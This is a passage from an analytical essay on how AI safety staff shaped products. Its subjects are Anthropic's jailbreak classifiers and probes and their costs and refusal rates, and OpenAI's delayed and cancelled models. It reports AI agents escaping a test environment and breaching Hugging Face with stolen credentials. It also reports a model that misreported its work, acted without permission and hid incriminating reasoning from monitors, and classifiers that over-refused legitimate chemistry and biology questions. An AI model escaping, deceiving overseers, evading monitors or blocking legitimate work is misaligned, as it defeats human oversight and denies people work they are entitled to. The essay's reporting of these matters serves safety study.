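Some classifiers run after the conversation, and these can be larger and more accurate than the live ones because no customer is waiting for them. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It estimated that a skilled person might need 50 hours to find a good one, so the top reward works out to $520 an hour. Contractors also watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details.

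When someone reports a jailbreak, staff can have a language model write many variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. This takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of testing and sometimes days to deploy the new version. In a trial on old attack data, training on variations of the earlier half of the attacks cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. However, the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so faster repairs can make the product worse for biologists.

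Anthropic tries to limit that harm with exemptions. Its staff manually review an organisation's legitimacy and security practices, and can then give it access to a model whose output the live classifiers don't restrict. Exemptions reduce the sales lost to false positives, but they take staff time and give attackers a reason to steal exempt accounts.

The published overhead figures count only computing, so they include none of this. Anthropic aimed for less than perfect protection, expecting a good, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It also rejected a stricter reading of its policy that would have required measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits".

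### The first system: January 2025

The researchers first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. No jailbreak in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

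The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second system, covering only chemical weapons, from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of allowed content. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. No human attackers had targeted this system, so the 95% is weaker evidence than the prototype's result.

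To measure the burden on ordinary users, the researchers ran the second system on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, chance could have moved the figure by nearly 0.2 points in either direction. The rise would have been larger with broader rules, since an improved system covering the prototype's wider range of weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

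Chemists would have noticed the classifiers much more than other users. The system blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. It wrongly blocked 26% of very hard chemistry questions written to test experts. An average over all users doesn't show this, because most people never ask Claude about chemistry.

Later tests showed that a determined attacker could beat this kind of system. In a public challenge with eight questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and they averaged 50.

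### The cheaper successor: January 2026

The old output classifier read Claude's reply without the question, which made some harmful replies hard to recognise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation. The new classifier halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but needed 50% more computing than the pair.

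The researchers reduced the compute the classifiers needed in two stages. First they added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the larger one. Then they replaced the smaller classifier with something that takes almost no compute to run.

This was a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Most of the computation goes into producing a, which Claude has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations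 per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe had the same labelling problem as the first output classifier. Two conversations may open identically and only one turn harmful, so ordinary training pushes the predicted probability of harm towards one half during an innocent opening. The researchers gave more weight to tokens where the probe's score was high, so that it could give such an opening a low score without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

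When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. Because a high probe score triggers this second check rather than an immediate refusal, the probe can flag harmless exchanges without annoying many customers.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of this traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

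| System | Computing used (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

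The fall in cost is well established, but the last system's gain in robustness over the previous one is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in the last system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, they would have found one or two, so the difference could easily be luck.

### What each overhead figure measures

Anthropic announced that the successor cut refusals by 87%, from the original's 0.38% to 0.05%. But the last-generation system had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probe. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries.

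Cunningham and colleagues reported a 40-fold reduction in computing relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four designs in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the last-generation system.

The original 23.7% is an estimate based on Anthropic's price list. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Anthropic then charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, so an average exchange cost about 6.7 cents. The classifiers mostly process input, and at Haiku's price of $0.80 per million input tokens they added about 1.6 cents, or just under 24%. Nearly all of the added cost came from processing long prompts. By the same method, the prototype, whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, would have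 added about 89%.

The percentage therefore depends heavily on the price of the guarded model. Opus 4 sold for five times as much per token as Sonnet, so the same Haiku classifiers would have added a little under 5% to the cost of Opus 4.

Dario Amodei gave a similar number in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that in some models the classifiers "are close to 5% of total inference costs" and cut into Anthropic's margins. He did not name the models or explain the calculation. His figure is a share of total inference costs, including the classifiers.

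Anthropic estimates that the successor would add 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". If that is 3.5% of the last-generation system's overhead, the older system would have added nearly 30% to the cost of Opus, far more than Amodei's 5%. Either the company measured computing and prices differently, or the models Amodei had in mind already used a cheaper system.

### The cost on a $100 million bill

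Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year running its models without classifiers and charges customers $150 million, for a gross profit of $50 million.

| Classifiers | Published overhead | Measured against | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical system, January 2025 | 23.7% | List-price cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $23.7 million |
| In use in some models, January 2026 | Close to 5% | Total inference cost, classifiers included | $5.3 million |
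| Successor, January 2026 | About 1% | Cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0 traffic | $1 million |

The middle row is $5.3 million rather than $5 million because the classifiers have to make up 5% of the larger, combined bill.

The first system would take almost half of the developer's gross profit, the one Amodei described about a tenth, and the successor about a fiftieth. The prototype, at 89%, would turn the profit into a $39 million loss. If chips are scarce, the losses are greater, because at these prices $5.3 million worth of computing would have brought in $7.9 million from customers.

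A developer would pay these amounts only if it ran classifiers on all its models, which Anthropic did not do. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, launched without the ASL-3 protections. Still, 5% of inference costs is a recurring expense, and a developer could stop paying it at any time by switching the classifiers off.

### Did the researchers win by making the safeguard cheap?

Much of the evidence supports the sceptic. Sharma and colleagues made "practical deployment viability" one of their three design goals. They set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within a fixed limit on extra false positives. The classifiers Anthropic put on Opus 4 were smaller than those in the earlier tests. Sharma and colleagues argued that the system was still practical with an overhead of 23.7%, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the first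 paper, wrote that this overhead and the refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

Nobody at Anthropic persuaded executives to accept a filter that refused 44% of traffic, or seems to have tried. If that had been the only filter available in May 2025, the company would have had to delay Opus 4, release it without adequate protection or amend its policy. An amendment seems the most likely of the three, because the company had relaxed its security promises eight days before the launch.

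But Anthropic was already using the classifiers when the researchers made them cheaper, which counts against the sceptic's view. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make sufficiently dangerous models hard to misuse, before it had even an expensive filter that could do this. It put classifiers on Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the 1% version the following January. Amodei's figure suggests that for at least part of that time the company paid several times as much as the successor would have cost.

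The sceptic also assumes that the safety team can't change what a safeguard costs. A developer adopts a safeguard when it costs no more than its leaders are willing to pay. Staff can therefore get one adopted by persuading leaders to pay more, which is what people usually mean by influence, or by reducing the cost. If leaders will pay up to 10% of inference costs, a team that cuts the cost of a filter from 24% to 5% gets it adopted without changing anyone's mind. That team has a large counterfactual influence, even though every safeguard it gets adopted this way will look cheap at the time.

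The research took a lot of staff time. The first paper has more than 40 authors and the second nearly 30, and some of them could have been improving the product instead. Anthropic has not published the cost of their time. Part of that cost was an investment in serving the same customers more cheaply, since the company would have had to run some kind of classifier anyway.

Developers are also more likely to keep a safeguard that costs less. Amodei worried that companies could save money by removing their classifiers and that nothing requires them to keep them. In the example above, a developer that removed its classifiers would save $5.3 million a year with the older system but only $1 million with the successor. Holden Karnofsky argues for cheap measures on these grounds, and there is some sign that the argument holds in practice. Amodei noted that some other companies also have classifiers,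 and Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI as using a two-stage system.

The classifiers are therefore a weak exception to the claim if the claim is only about price. They accounted for around 5% of inference costs on some models, which is material but modest, and their cost soon fell. The classifiers are much better evidence that staff made a difference. The low computing cost applies only to narrow rules about weapons, and it does not include the customers a developer may lose when it blocks whole areas of legitimate work, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

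### From the research team to the product

Mrinank Sharma, the first paper's lead author, joined Anthropic in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Ethan Perez, another safety researcher, supervised the early stages of the classifier project, and Sharma later took over. Sharma also led Anthropic's safeguards research team when it launched in 2025.

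The team had senior support from the start. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who also served as Responsible Scaling Officer, helped decide the project's scope, and Jan Leike supported Sharma in running it. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). The paper describes the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its safety policy. Anthropic's leadership seems to have requested the work rather than resisted it.

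The lists of contributors show how the work moved into the product. In the first paper, three people built the part that checks replies as Claude writes them, with help from two others. In the second, 14 of the 29 authors worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and another helped monitor the classifiers on live traffic. Several of the original researchers, including Jerry Wei, Hoagy Cunningham and Alwin Peng, stayed on to develop the successor, and Anthropic kept people on the problem for a year after it had a system good enough to launch.

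### Sharma's resignation

Sharma resigned in February 2026, a month after the second paper. Hawley (2026) printed Sharma's full letter to colleagues in *A 'World in Peril'*. In it, Sharma listed developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and "actually putting those defences into production" among the things he was glad to have done. He evidently saw deploying the classifiers as a separate achievement from inventing them.

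He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But he praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He planned to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

The letter drew about a million views on X within two days, Fortune reported, and many readers took it as a warning about Anthropic. Gizmodo mocked its "extreme vagueposting", which is harsh but partly fair, because Sharma named no decision he disagreed with and expressed concern about many crises besides AI. The letter is not evidence that executives resisted the classifiers or tried to weaken them.

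His testimony is somewhat credible because it is mixed. He counted the classifiers as a success but also mentioned the pressures, which someone trying only to flatter or damage the company would not have done. Joe Benton, who co-wrote the first paper, was blunter about competitive pressure when he left Anthropic six months later. Both men had helped build the classifiers, one of the few safeguards with a published cost, but neither took them as proof that the company was doing enough.

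## 2024 to October 2026: Products OpenAI withheld or delayed

Anthropic's founders wanted strong safeguards from the start, so its classifiers are weak evidence of what safety staff can persuade less willing executives to adopt. OpenAI provides better evidence. Its safety staff had lost several disputes over GPT-4, and Jan Leike left in 2024 complaining that the company put products first. Yet in the next two years OpenAI held back or delayed several products, and in September 2026 it scrapped a model shortly before the planned launch.

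| Product | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine, a voice-cloning tool | Gave it only to selected partners from March 2024 | Still no general release a year later |
| ChatGPT Agent | Launched it in July 2025 under stronger biological safeguards | Safeguards later extended to other models |
| gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights | Postponed it in June and July 2025 | Released in August 2025 |
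| Sexual content for adults | Announced it in October 2025, then postponed it repeatedly | No launch date in September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed its development in August 2026 | Released on 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled its October 2026 launch | Not released |

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had been developing it since late 2022 and presented it on 29 March 2024, but let only a small group of "trusted partners" use it, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The obvious danger was impersonation. That January, New Hampshire voters had received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and in February the US communications regulator made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal.

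OpenAI was already earning money from the same technology. It had used Voice Engine for ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, as it explained in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, and it began selling speech generation to developers in November 2023. Customers of these products chose from a fixed set of voices, and OpenAI withheld only the ability to copy a voice of their choice.

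Other companies sold voice cloning. One of them, the start-up ElevenLabs, reported annualized revenue of about $330 million by the end of 2025, though much of it came from other speech products. If cloning brought in a third of that revenue and OpenAI could have earned half as much from it, OpenAI gave up about $55 million a year. Both fractions are guesses, but $55 million is only about 0.4% of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025.

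OpenAI may have restricted voice cloning because it feared embarrassment in an election year. The law does not explain the restriction, because the ban applied to people who made the calls, not to companies that sold cloning tools. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers, and OpenAI withdrew it. The dispute came too late to have caused the original decision, but it gave the company another reason to keep waiting.

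It is unclear who inside OpenAI wanted to withhold Voice Engine. The company had been showing synthetic voices to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, so its leaders evidently understood the risk early, and there is no sign that anyone had to persuade them. The restraint was real and it lasted, but OpenAI gave up little by holding the tool back, and the case is little help in judging how much power the safety staff had.

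### ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and build spreadsheets without a person directing each step. It was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). A model at that level can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

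The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. The two policies define catastrophe almost identically, and a High rating, like ASL-3, requires stronger protection for the weights and the released product.

OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that Agent was dangerous enough for a High rating. It applied the rating as a precaution, and Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months before. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis posted on LessWrong, noted that Agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released o3 without a High rating, so a product manager could reasonably have argued for releasing Agent without one.

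The safeguards work in layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for biological information that could help an attacker, even if the information also has peaceful uses. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines what kind of biological information is involved and whether to block the answer. Staff can ban users who keep trying to get such information.

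Most users never trigger the second monitor, and this also keeps computing costs down, as it does in Anthropic's two-stage system. Biologists bear most of the burden, as chemists did with Anthropic's early classifiers. A researcher who asks Agent to compare ways of growing a virus may get a vague answer or none, even with a good reason for asking.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly defended the rating against people who think models only repeat what a search engine would find (quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company in *Risky Business* for acting before it had proof. But OpenAI launched the product, and Anthropic had already shown that a developer could add such safeguards without losing its customers. The episode resembles Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 on a smaller scale,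 in that an existing policy gave safety staff a strong argument and the company accepted a modest, continuing cost.

That burden has since grown. In 2026 OpenAI gave *GPT-5.5 Instant* the High rating for both biology and cybersecurity, the first time one of its fast Instant models had received it. Extending the safeguards to another line of models suggests that OpenAI was not trying to drop them quietly.

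### OpenAI trains its open model to do harm

In early 2025, OpenAI announced that it would publish the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. Competitors, including the Chinese developer Qwen, were already giving away strong models. On 10 June, Sam Altman postponed the release until later in the summer, and the French company Mistral launched a series of reasoning models the same day, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI delays the release of new open model until later this summer*. Altman attributed this first delay to an unexpected research result rather than to safety.

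In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed the model again, this time for more safety tests. "This is new for us and we want to get it right," he wrote (quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*). Aidan Clark, who oversaw the project, called the model's abilities "phenomenal" but wanted more time to make sure the company would be proud of it "along every axis".

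OpenAI had to test gpt-oss differently from ChatGPT because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further and remove its refusals. Good behaviour at release therefore gives little assurance that the model will stay safe. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did what a capable attacker would do and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

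For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with other models:

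- The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in both fields.
- It may have been slightly better at biology than other models with downloadable weights, but did not advance much beyond them.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

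The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it seems, because less than three weeks earlier OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High even though it scored about the same as o3 on the dangerous-capability tests. If the company could not rule out the danger from Agent, then o3 was close to the High threshold, and gpt-oss, which was somewhat weaker than o3, had a thinner safety margin than "below" suggests. OpenAI could reply that Agent's tools made it riskier than its scores indicated. But OpenAI could not undo the release of gpt-oss, which was a reason to demand a wider margin than for a product it could switch off.

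On most of the biology tests, some other downloadable model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. That makes this release less harmful, but the same argument could be used to excuse any small step beyond what is already public. OpenAI's case for releasing the full GPT-2 had the same weakness.

The safety delay lasted about three weeks and did OpenAI little harm. OpenAI planned to give the model away, so it lost no direct sales. It did lose some attention, because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on the day of the July postponement. Kimi K2 was a much larger model and reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI could have wanted time to improve a model that was about to look weak, and Clark's phrase "every axis" is consistent with that. The study is better evidence of a safety motive, because researchers would have had little reason to spend time on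 it if the company only wanted higher coding scores.

The staff secured a serious test before an irreversible step. The result favoured release, so nobody found out whether OpenAI's executives would have held back the release after a bad result.

### Sexual content for adults

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI first needed a way to estimate users' ages, and it postponed the launch several times. By September 2026 the feature had no launch date and the old restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had in effect shelved the plan but was still considering it.

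In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive who had objected to the coming release. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The order of events doesn't establish why she was fired. But if her objection had prevailed, one would expect OpenAI to have said so, and it instead kept preparing the launch after she left.

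A lawsuit and regulatory scrutiny are other good explanations for the delay. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the following month US regulators began asking chatbot companies about their products' effects on children. An age check that let even a small share of teenagers into sexual conversations would have given the parents and the regulators more evidence. Even a fairly accurate check can fail badly with this many users. If, to use invented numbers, 10 million minors used the service and the check mistook 5% of them for adults, half a million children would have access to sexual conversations.

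If the mode had attracted half a million extra subscribers at $20 a month, it would have brought in $120 million a year, over twice the estimate for voice cloning. The number of subscribers is again a guess. OpenAI probably lost much of this revenue rather than deferring it, because adults who want such conversations can already have them elsewhere, including with the sexualised companions that Elon Musk's xAI introduced in 2025.

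This safeguard may have been the most expensive of the first four, but lawsuits and an unfinished age check explain more of it than they do of the other three. Even if safety staff were right about the risk, they may not be why OpenAI waited.

### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a major hub for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

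OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually restored the work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

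By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical, the cybersecurity level above High. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

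OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had previously missed some training and research runs in which models used tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token, much as Anthropic's probes do, and pass anything suspicious to larger models that examine what the monitored model did and why. OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about $20 million, nearly four times the $5.3 million in the earlier example based on Dario Amodei's figure. The comparison is rough because Amodei was describing the cost of serving customers, while OpenAI's estimate comes from training and evaluation.

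OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. By then it had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It extended the monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involved tools, "with significant compute cost", as it wrote in *Safety overview* (2026).

This delay was a much larger sacrifice than the earlier ones. OpenAI held up its most valuable research days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another firm's servers, which any sensible board would have wanted to be sure could not happen again. The US government was also working out how to evaluate new models, although a White House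 official said OpenAI had reported the delay voluntarily.

The staff's role shows mainly in the framework they had prepared and the tests behind it. Without these, OpenAI could have fixed the security hole and carried on with Astra. Employees also put pressure on the company. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, gave a second-hand account in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers were seriously worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought. That summer, 394 OpenAI employees had also signed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI, and the company endorsed it.

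One of the new rules lets staff stop an activity as well as advise on it. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. By contrast, the ten employees in Buck Shlegeris's careless company could never have interrupted a training run.

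### GPT-6.1 Astra is cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two ways. It was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

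This is the best evidence from OpenAI that insiders can win more than minor concessions. The company had a more capable product and a launch date, but did not ship the product after its own staff found the fault. In most of the other cases, it is hard to say what executives would have done without the safety team, but here OpenAI had at least planned to release the model.

However, OpenAI lost less than it had spent on training GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Customers already had new models to pay for, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue the improved model would have brought in. It can also reuse much of the work in later models.

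The two faults were also commercial problems, since a business that gives an agent free access to its files wants an accurate report of what the agent did. A company with no safety staff might have held back the same model for poor quality. I doubt that quality was the only reason, because developers regularly release models with known faults and fix them later, but there is no sign that Jain's team had to overcome much resistance.

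### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Three days after the cancellation, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

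OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. In a later statement, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

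The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking information to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each gave a different account of what had gone wrong:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
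- Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been seeking agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

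Balesni's project concerned a safeguard that OpenAI relies on. Models such as Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. Korbak had been trying to find out why. The letter urged frontier companies not to adopt changes that would make models even harder to monitor. Companies could have to give up a lot to comply if such changes also make models more capable.

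Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted by Chan). The three researchers' accounts support this only in part. Wang's dispute was about an inbox and had no obvious connection to her safety work. Korbak's and Balesni's disputes were about what they told outsiders, an area where a safety researcher's duties are bound to conflict with a company's wish for secrecy. OpenAI may have had a sound case against any of them, but it has not disclosed the specifics, whereas the researchers have published details that OpenAI could contradict if they were false.

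The dismissals show that executives can quickly remove members of a safety team, even one that can halt a training run. Korbak and Balesni were dismissed even though they had worked on the investigation that led to OpenAI's costliest act of restraint, and Balesni had access to the board. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

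The safety staff did have some influence. In almost the same week, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its testers' evidence. Colleagues will notice that executives can accept a safety team's findings about a model and still punish team members for how they handle information.

The firings may weaken the staff's influence later. Employees who can't tell which conversations with an auditor might get them fired will probably tell auditors less, even if OpenAI never intended that. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Whether OpenAI keeps that promise will be better evidence of its motives than either side's account of the firings.

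## April to June 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software and building working attacks on them. Anthropic announced the decision on 7 April 2026, almost six months before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for being dishonest and overconfident. More than fifty organisations got access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The public first got a model of this class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with broad blocks on dangerous subjects.

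### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker might use, and an exploit is a working attack built on one. Many vulnerabilities only let an attacker crash the program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes rare skill. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos, could find vulnerabilities but hardly ever exploit them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the new model. They gave it a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection, asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and test its ideas. The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker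 crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

Several tests compare Mythos with Opus 4.6. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce a known flaw from a rough description, while the other tests require it to develop exploits. University researchers led the work on two of the exploit tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results from both in May.

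| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced, out of 1,507 | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source projects: complete takeovers of fully updated programs | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits within two hours, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full control of a browser component, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |

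Mythos was only somewhat better than Opus 4.6 at reproducing known flaws but far better at exploiting them. Cheng and colleagues called this skill "one of our primary motivations" for limiting the release. The ExploitGym and ExploitBench results came too late to influence that decision, but they suggest Anthropic's testers judged the model correctly.

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all of Mythos's successes relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos still did better than the older models.

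The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Mythos attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the only model to finish the attack, which the institute estimated would take a highly skilled person 20 hours, according to the newspaper column *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026).

In the outside tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders. Mythos could not complete an attack on simulated industrial systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a closed-off computer for running untrusted programs). The danger was therefore clearest for organisations that neglect their security, which also tend to be slow to install software fixes.

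### Project Glasswing

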